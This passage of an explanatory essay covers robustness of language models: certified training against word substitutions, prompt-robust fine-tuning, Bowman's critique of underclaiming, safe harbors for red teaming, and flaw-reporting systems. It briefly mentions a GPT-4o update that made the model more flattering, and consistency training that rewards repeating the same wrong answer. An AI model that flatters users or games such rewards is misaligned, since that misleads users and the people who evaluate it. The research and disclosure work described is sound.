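1. For each position in the text, take the embeddings of the original word and all its substitutes. Record the lowest and highest value of each number in them.
2. Carry these ranges through the model's calculations, working out the lowest and highest value that each step could produce.
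3. Check the range of the final score. If the whole range falls on the side of the correct label, no combination of listed words can change the answer.

Many steps in a model multiply each input by a weight *a*ⱼ and add a constant *b*. If input *j* can range from *l*ⱼ to *u*ⱼ, the highest possible output is

$$u = \sum_{a_j > 0} a_j u_j + \sum_{a_j < 0} a_j l_j + b$$

Swapping *u*ⱼ and *l*ⱼ gives the lowest.

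Suppose a tiny model represents each word by one number and calls a two-word review positive if 1.5 times the first number, minus the second, minus 0.5, is above zero. (These numbers are invented.) The review is "great film". "Great" is 2.0, and its substitutes are "good" at 1.2 and "terrific" at 2.3, so the first range is 1.2 to 2.3. "Film" is −0.1 and can become "movie" at 0.2. The lowest possible score is

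$$1.5 \times 1.2 - 0.2 - 0.5 = 1.1$$

This is above zero, so the model must label all six versions positive.

In a real model, the ranges also include combinations of numbers that don't correspond to any listed word. The ranges can grow so wide that the method proves nothing, even if the model is right about every version. Jia and colleagues therefore trained their models to keep the ranges narrow, by minimising a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the calculated upper limit on the loss that any combination of substitutes could cause.

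For one film-review model, the table compares this with ordinary training and with adding four randomly altered copies of each review to the training data. It gives accuracy, in percent, when a genetic algorithm searched for harmful substitutions, and the share of reviews for which the method could prove that every version got the right label:

| Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
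|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| With altered copies | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| Certified | 75.0 | 74.2 |

The search may miss some harmful combinations and the proof may miss some safe reviews, so the true figure lies between the two columns. For certified training, that is between 74.2% and 75.0%. Certified training also lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. On SNLI, a simple model's accuracy fell from 83% to 79%.

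The guarantee covers only the listed substitutions, not typos, added words or paraphrases in a different order. About half of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary had no listed substitutes, so the guarantee does not cover replacing them. The method also depends on the list being right. If a substitute changes the correct answer, as replacing "kid" with "girl" can in an inference item, certified training teaches the model to ignore a difference in meaning.

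These were small models of older designs. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) extended the guarantee to BERT with a different method, which combines the model's answers to randomly altered copies of a text. Statistics on those answers can prove that no allowed substitution would change the combined result. The method needs only black-box access, but it still covers only a fixed list of synonyms.

Whether such a guarantee is worth losing eight points of accuracy depends on who writes the inputs. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) reports that harmful substitutions exist for almost every text but make up a very small share of the possible ones. In about 91% of the cases examined, a model had more than a 90% chance of withstanding a random substitution. For ordinary film reviews, the loss of accuracy probably outweighs the benefit. The owner of a spam filter might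 reasonably accept that loss, because spammers look for the harmful substitutions.

### Training large models to tolerate rewording

Researchers have recently tried to make large language models less sensitive to the wording of a prompt. In *PAFT*, Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025) prepared many differently worded prompts for the same task and varied them at random during fine-tuning, so that the model couldn't depend on any one of them. They report that the model also became robust to prompts it had not trained on.

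In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) compared several such methods on four open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others from different kinds of task, so the models had not trained on the test tasks or their prompts. The most reliable method was to use many wordings across training but only one in each batch, the group of examples a model processes before its parameters are adjusted.

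Compared with training on one wording per dataset, this raised Llama 3.2 1B's score on its worst wording from 0.210 to 0.363, and Qwen3 0.6B's from 0.308 to 0.449. (Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how closely the words of an answer match the correct one.) Training for longer on a single wording didn't produce the same improvement. These gains on unfamiliar prompts were smaller for the larger models, and several methods significantly lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on its worst wording. With every method, a gap of 40% to 57% of performance remained between the best and worst wordings.

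Two more elaborate methods usually did no better. One, PPCL, adds a penalty when the model's output probabilities differ between two wordings of the same question. It gave the two Llama models the most consistent outputs of any method on new examples from the training tasks. But on the unfamiliar tasks, Llama 3.2 1B was less consistent with PPCL than with any other method that used several wordings. The model had learned to be consistent on the kinds of prompt in its training, much as BiDAF had learned to handle AddSent's usual sentences.

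Consistency can also improve without the answers getting better. When Sadrieh and Štefánik put all the wordings of an example into the same batch, the scores moved closer together mainly because the best scores fell. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) defines consistency training as rewarding similar outputs without needing correct answers. A model could earn a perfect reward by giving the same wrong answer every time. PPCL reduces this risk by also training on correct answers.

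Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), looked more closely at why mixing wordings in a batch works poorly. For 57% of the parameters, at least two wordings produced changes in opposite directions, which partly cancel out when the training algorithm averages them. If three wordings would change one parameter by 0.6, 0.4 and −0.7, for example, the average change is only 0.1. One of the thesis's methods discards very small changes, picks the dominant direction and averages only the changes in that direction, which here gives 0.5.

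When all of a model's parameters were trained, this method and a related one nearly halved the variation in results between wordings of the same example, with little loss of accuracy. That matters because no single wording was best for every example, so a user can't solve the problem by finding one good prompt. But the joint study trained all the parameters of only its two smallest models, and neither study shows whether the method would help the strongest models of 2026.

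Similar training may help agents, which act by calling tools such as a search function. The method in *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) renames and reorders the tools, then trains the agent to give equivalent choices similar probabilities with the original and altered tools.

### How to tell whether a repair works

A repair should work on kinds of failure that the developers had not seen when they made it, not just on new examples of the old one. Retraining had already exposed BiDAF to the trick used in AddSent, although the test passages were new. It raised BiDAF's score by 35.6 points on AddSent but by only 4.9 on the changed version, about 14% as much.

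Some studies don't check whether a fix also works on other kinds of failure. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) fine-tuned models on 13 kinds of altered data, but it tested each model trained on a single kind only on unaltered tasks and on alterations of the same general level. Those tests can't show whether training on one level of alteration protects against another. The Allen Institute made the same error when it corrected a famous mistake in its Delphi demo, fixing one answer about genocide but not a close variant.

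It helps if someone other than the repair's designer chooses the new failures, since the designer will tend to think of ones the repair already handles. The tests also need replacing, because developers can train on any failure they know about. The improvement on AddSent that came with pretraining is more convincing because it didn't depend on training on misleading sentences.

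## How should failures be reported and cited?

Pretraining had removed most of AddSent's effect by 2019, but papers kept citing the 2017 scores as if they described the latest models. Bowman calls this underclaiming, which means saying or implying that current systems are less capable than they are. He argues that it is more harmful than it seems.

### Old results in new papers

One of his examples is an award-winning 2020 paper by Tal Linzen. It cited Jia and Liang to support the claim that "current deep learning systems" behave unpredictably, and unlike people, on data from a new source. But the models Jia and Liang tested all predated pretraining.

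The claim itself was partly right. Models lost far more accuracy than people did on the Reddit and Amazon tests by Miller and colleagues, so those tests would have been better evidence that models differ from people. But they are also evidence against "unpredictably", because models' SQuAD scores predicted their scores on these tests quite well.

Even new studies of failure often examine old models. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of NAACL 2021, a leading conference on language processing. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and five examined only BERT, which came out in autumn 2018. The median time from a model's release to the paper about it was nearly three years, compared with two years at another conference later in 2021.

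Ten papers is a small sample. Some delay is also reasonable, because careful analysis takes time and researchers who want to explain a known failure need the model that showed it. But readers of the literature end up comparing the successes of new models with the failures of old ones. On one test of common-sense reasoning, BERT scored slightly below chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model with a very similar design, scored 96%. Researchers could often have run the same analysis on both with little extra work.

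Papers also turn philosophical arguments into claims about performance. Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that a system that learns only from the form of language can't learn its meaning, because meaning connects language to something outside it. Bowman accepts this under some definitions of "meaning". The argument doesn't predict how well a model will translate or answer questions, yet one later paper cited it as a finding that models succeed only by exploiting biased patterns. Another cited it to justify a new training technique, although a model trained that way would still learn only from text.

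### What underclaiming costs

Bowman warns that researchers who think a résumé-screening program is biased can hurt their case by stressing how little it understands in the hope that companies will stop using it. A company that finds the program useful has little reason to believe people who say it doesn't work, and may then ignore them when they correctly say that it discriminates. This prediction is plausible, but Bowman gives no case of it happening.

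Underclaiming also makes it harder to prepare for stronger models. Bowman expected language technology to bring upheavals in education, medicine and law over many years or decades, and to make mass surveillance and misinformation campaigns more effective. He took seriously the arguments that highly capable AI could cause a catastrophe, though he found none of them conclusive. Governments and researchers can't judge how urgently to act if they believe models still fail as they did several years ago. An accurate record of what models can do would also help to show whether the fears are exaggerated.

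There is a more ordinary cost as well, which is that researchers waste time on problems that newer models no longer have.

### Do researchers underclaim to fight hype?

Bowman presents underclaiming largely as a well-meant reaction to hype. Some readers accepted his examples but doubted that this was the main motive. They pointed out that academics in many fields make earlier work look weak, including fields with no hype to counter. Researchers with a new method want the old ones to score badly so the improvement looks large. They also need a problem for their method to solve, and a famous failure provides one. Others copy a citation from an earlier paper without checking which models the original study tested.

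This explanation fits the paper with the new training technique better than Bowman's does, because someone trying to lower expectations would be unlikely to announce a fix in the same paper. It is a weaker fit for papers that only analyse existing models, because their authors have no system of their own to promote. Habit and the convenience of a familiar model probably matter more in those papers.

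The Delphi paper shows how a weak baseline can mislead readers without any false numbers. In the introduction to the 2025 version, Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi's accuracy of 92.8% with that of "off-the-shelf" models, which they put at 60.2% to 79.5%. Their results section gives a higher figure for GPT-3:

| Model | Examples of the task in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | none | 60.2% |
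| GPT-3 | some | 82.8% |
| GPT-4 | none | 79.5% |
| Delphi (after training on the task) | none | 92.8% |

GPT-3 with examples did better than any model in the introduction's range, including the much newer GPT-4. Delphi led GPT-3 by 32.6 points in the first comparison and 10.0 in the second. Much of GPT-3's apparent ignorance of morality therefore probably came from unfamiliarity with the task or the expected form of answer. Delphi did fairly well with little training data, reaching 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of its data.

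The range in the introduction is a consistent comparison, because all the models in it were given no examples. But the introduction doesn't mention that condition, and it describes the models' moral sense as "limited". Delphi would still have been clearly ahead if the range had included the 82.8%.

### The opposite error

A weak baseline understates what one model can do and makes another look more impressive, so the same number can lead to both underclaiming and overclaiming. Bowman thinks overclaiming is probably worst in company publicity and the news. One of his examples is a 2017 *Huffington Post* headline claiming that Facebook had shut down a robot after it invented a language. Researchers also overclaim, and he writes that a prominent 2018 paper did so severely when it claimed that machine translation had reached human parity, by any ordinary idea of human-level translation.

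Overclaiming can encourage companies to use unreliable systems where mistakes do serious harm. It was arguably the bigger problem in 2017, when near-human scores on SQuAD hid how easily one misleading sentence could make a model answer wrongly. Overclaiming also contributes to underclaiming, because it's rational to distrust an impressive score after several earlier ones have led to disappointment.

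### Bowman's remedies

Bowman proposes a rule of thumb for anyone who describes a model's failure on a test. The description should make clear:

- what kind of model failed
- whether it is significantly less capable than the best current model for the task
- whether somebody designed the test to trick that model or a similar one

Under this rule, the claim "reading-comprehension models fail when someone adds a misleading sentence" would become something like "sixteen models from before pretraining, much weaker than today's, often failed when someone added a misleading sentence".

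Reports of good behaviour need a date as well. Bowman applies the rule only to failures, reasoning that developers try to repeat successes, but not failures, in each new generation of models, so an old success is more likely to hold. This is usually a fair assumption, but OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model more prone to flattery.

He also wants reviewers to demand as much evidence for a negative claim as for a positive one, even when the negative claim sounds modest. Better benchmarks would give people firmer grounds for saying a model works. Better software would let researchers rerun an old analysis on each new model, the most direct remedy for the three-year delay. He hopes researchers can predict what larger models will be able to do and prepare tests in advance. He notes that such forecasts had mostly predicted a model's loss, which is hard to translate into practical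 abilities.

### When testing can cost someone their account

Better citations correct the public record, but only the developer can fix a closed model. Testers usually need an account to test such a model, and the developer can cancel the account.

A company's usage policy lists what users may not do with its model. Breaking the policy also breaks the terms of service, so the company may suspend the account or sue. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues reviewed the rules of seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and found that terms intended to deter misuse also restricted research. For example, a tester measuring how often a model produces misinformation has to try to make it produce some, which the policy may forbid.

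Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during good-faith research, but withheld most of the details to protect the people involved. In one public case, the artist Reid Southen, one of Longpre's co-authors, reported that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning, and he lost hundreds of dollars in fees.

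Much of this evidence comes from the researchers' own experience and that of their colleagues. As they acknowledge, it leaves out people the terms deterred from testing at all, so it can't show how much research the terms prevented. They observed that most testing focused on models from Meta and OpenAI. Testers could download Meta's Llama 2 and run it without an account, and OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely.

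Some researchers have asked companies for two promises, called safe harbors. The legal safe harbor is a promise not to sue researchers who follow published rules. Those rules would require researchers to protect users' privacy, report problems promptly and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The technical safe harbor is a promise not to suspend these researchers' accounts, with an open appeals process for mistaken suspensions. Universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance, so that companies would not choose who gets these protections.

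Both promises depend on how a researcher behaved, so malicious users couldn't gain protection just by calling themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues also insisted that the company shouldn't be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time. A company's promise can't protect anyone from criminal charges. Governments would have to act to provide that protection.

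OpenAI extended its existing protection to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, although that finding is based on the 2024 review.

### How a flaw differs from a software bug

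Longpre also led a 2025 proposal from more than 30 researchers, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. He called the existing situation "a little bit of the Wild West", according to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. People either emailed the developer about a flaw and heard nothing more, or posted it on social media to shame the company, and neither approach ensured that the flaw was fixed.

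The researchers wanted to borrow from computer security, where companies have long had procedures for outsiders to report bugs. As Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) explains, they proposed a standard report form with rules of conduct and repeated the call for legal and technical protection. They also proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center, a public record of known flaws and what developers had done about them. A shared record is useful because models with similar designs or training data often have the same flaws.

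A flaw in a model is harder to handle than a typical software bug. A programmer can often trace a bug to particular lines of code, change them and rerun the failed case. A language model's wrong answer comes from the same parameters as its right ones, so there may be no separate part to repair. The model may also answer correctly on the next try, and people may disagree about whether the first answer was wrong.

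These differences affect how much secrecy makes sense. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. A vulnerability is reproducible, clearly undesirable and open to malicious use, and it has a specific technical fix. Transluce warns the developer about vulnerabilities before publishing, since early publication could help attackers. It counts most problems with a model's behaviour, including unreliability, as behavioural flaws. There is usually little reason to keep an ordinary wrong answer secret, because attackers gain nothing from it and users may need the warning.

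### What companies and governments had adopted by late 2026

Companies had made some of the promises that researchers wanted, though mainly for security problems and serious harms. HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that pay outsiders for finding faults (bug bounties), published a standard safe harbor for good-faith AI testing on 20 January 2026. Companies that choose to adopt it promise not to take legal action against researchers and to support them if someone else does, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal officer noted that the department's policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research.

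OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, launched on 25 March (OpenAI, 2026), accepts serious safety problems that are not security vulnerabilities. Outside the listed categories, OpenAI may reward a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps" (quoted in ITPro, *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*). Many failures that researchers have found since 2017, such as weaknesses with negation or word order, would not qualify because no single repair would fix them. In November, OpenAI raised the top reward in its bug bounty to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026).

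A tester who wants to tell several developers about the same flaw still has to fill in many forms. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security organisations and public databases. The systems' forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Developers said they needed to know the model's version, how the tester had accessed it and where the tester was, but most forms asked only for the model's name. The researchers found little evidence that developers published the reports or shared them with competitors.

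Their own system, FLARE-AI, has six required questions and can prepare one report for many recipients. It accepts reports of flaws that haven't yet harmed anyone. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design. When the system opened as a demo in July 2026, it could deliver reports to only a few organisations, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. Its makers haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

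Selected evaluators have gained more access than the public. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science. In October Anthropic gave METR staff access to its offices and internal tools. In *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, a commentary on the announcement, Neely (2026) explains that METR can publish its risk assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove material only in categories set beforehand, though it decides what belongs in them. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. This addresses one of the main objections to company-run access, but only for a few people and mostly for severe risks.

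Governments have focused on disclosure by companies and on incidents, meaning events that have already caused harm or broken a policy. Longpre and colleagues describe the EU's AI Act and the US government's AI Action Plan as early steps towards compulsory incident reporting. According to OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, California and New York have disclosure rules for the most advanced models, and Illinois requires independent checks of key disclosures. If a tester finds that a model often misreads a certain kind of sentence, but no one is known to have been harmed, the finding does not count as an incident.

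### What a useful failure report contains

Such a tester can still publish a report that others can check. It should give the model and version, the date, the exact input, the settings, the number of tries, the failure rate and a human baseline. The version and date matter because a provider can change a model without changing its name. The number of tries matters because a persistent tester can get a wrong answer from almost any model. If a model fails with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of at least one failure in *n* tries is

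$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

A model that is right 98% of the time has a 64% chance of giving at least one wrong answer in 50 tries. A screenshot of that answer would look the same as one from a model that always fails.

Suppose someone gives a model the comment "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" and asks whether it is positive or negative. The model answers "negative". In 2019 Microsoft's and Amazon's sentiment services failed every test of this type, so the tester might be tempted to post that AI still can't handle negation. A useful report would look more like this, with an invented model and invented results:

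| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Model A 2.1, 8 billion parameters, much weaker than the best current models |
| Date and access | 5 December 2026, downloaded weights on the tester's own computer |
| Exact input | The full instruction and 100 sentences with the pattern "I thought the … would be …, but it wasn't" |
| Settings | Temperature (which controls randomness) 0.7, limit of 500 tokens, no tools |
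| Tries | 5 for each sentence, 500 in total, with every answer saved |
| Failure rate | 60 of 500 answers wrong (12%) |
| Same sentences ending "and it was" | 5 of 500 answers wrong (1%) |
| Human baseline | 6 of 300 answers wrong (2%), from three people who each read all 100 sentences |

The comparison with "and it was" suggests that the model has trouble with the negation, not with the subject or the instruction. The human baseline shows that the sentences are clear to most readers. Before publishing, the tester should check that none of the 60 wrong answers was a correct answer in an unexpected format.

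The tester should also report how the errors were distributed across the sentences. If nine sentences failed on all five tries, they account for 45 of the 60 errors, and running them again would reveal little. Testing another hundred sentences would make the estimate more reliable. Because the tester chose a pattern that older systems had failed on, the 12% error rate applies only to this pattern, not to film or airline reviews in general.

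Anyone who cites the 12% result in 2028 should give the model version and date, or first run the saved sentences on a current model.
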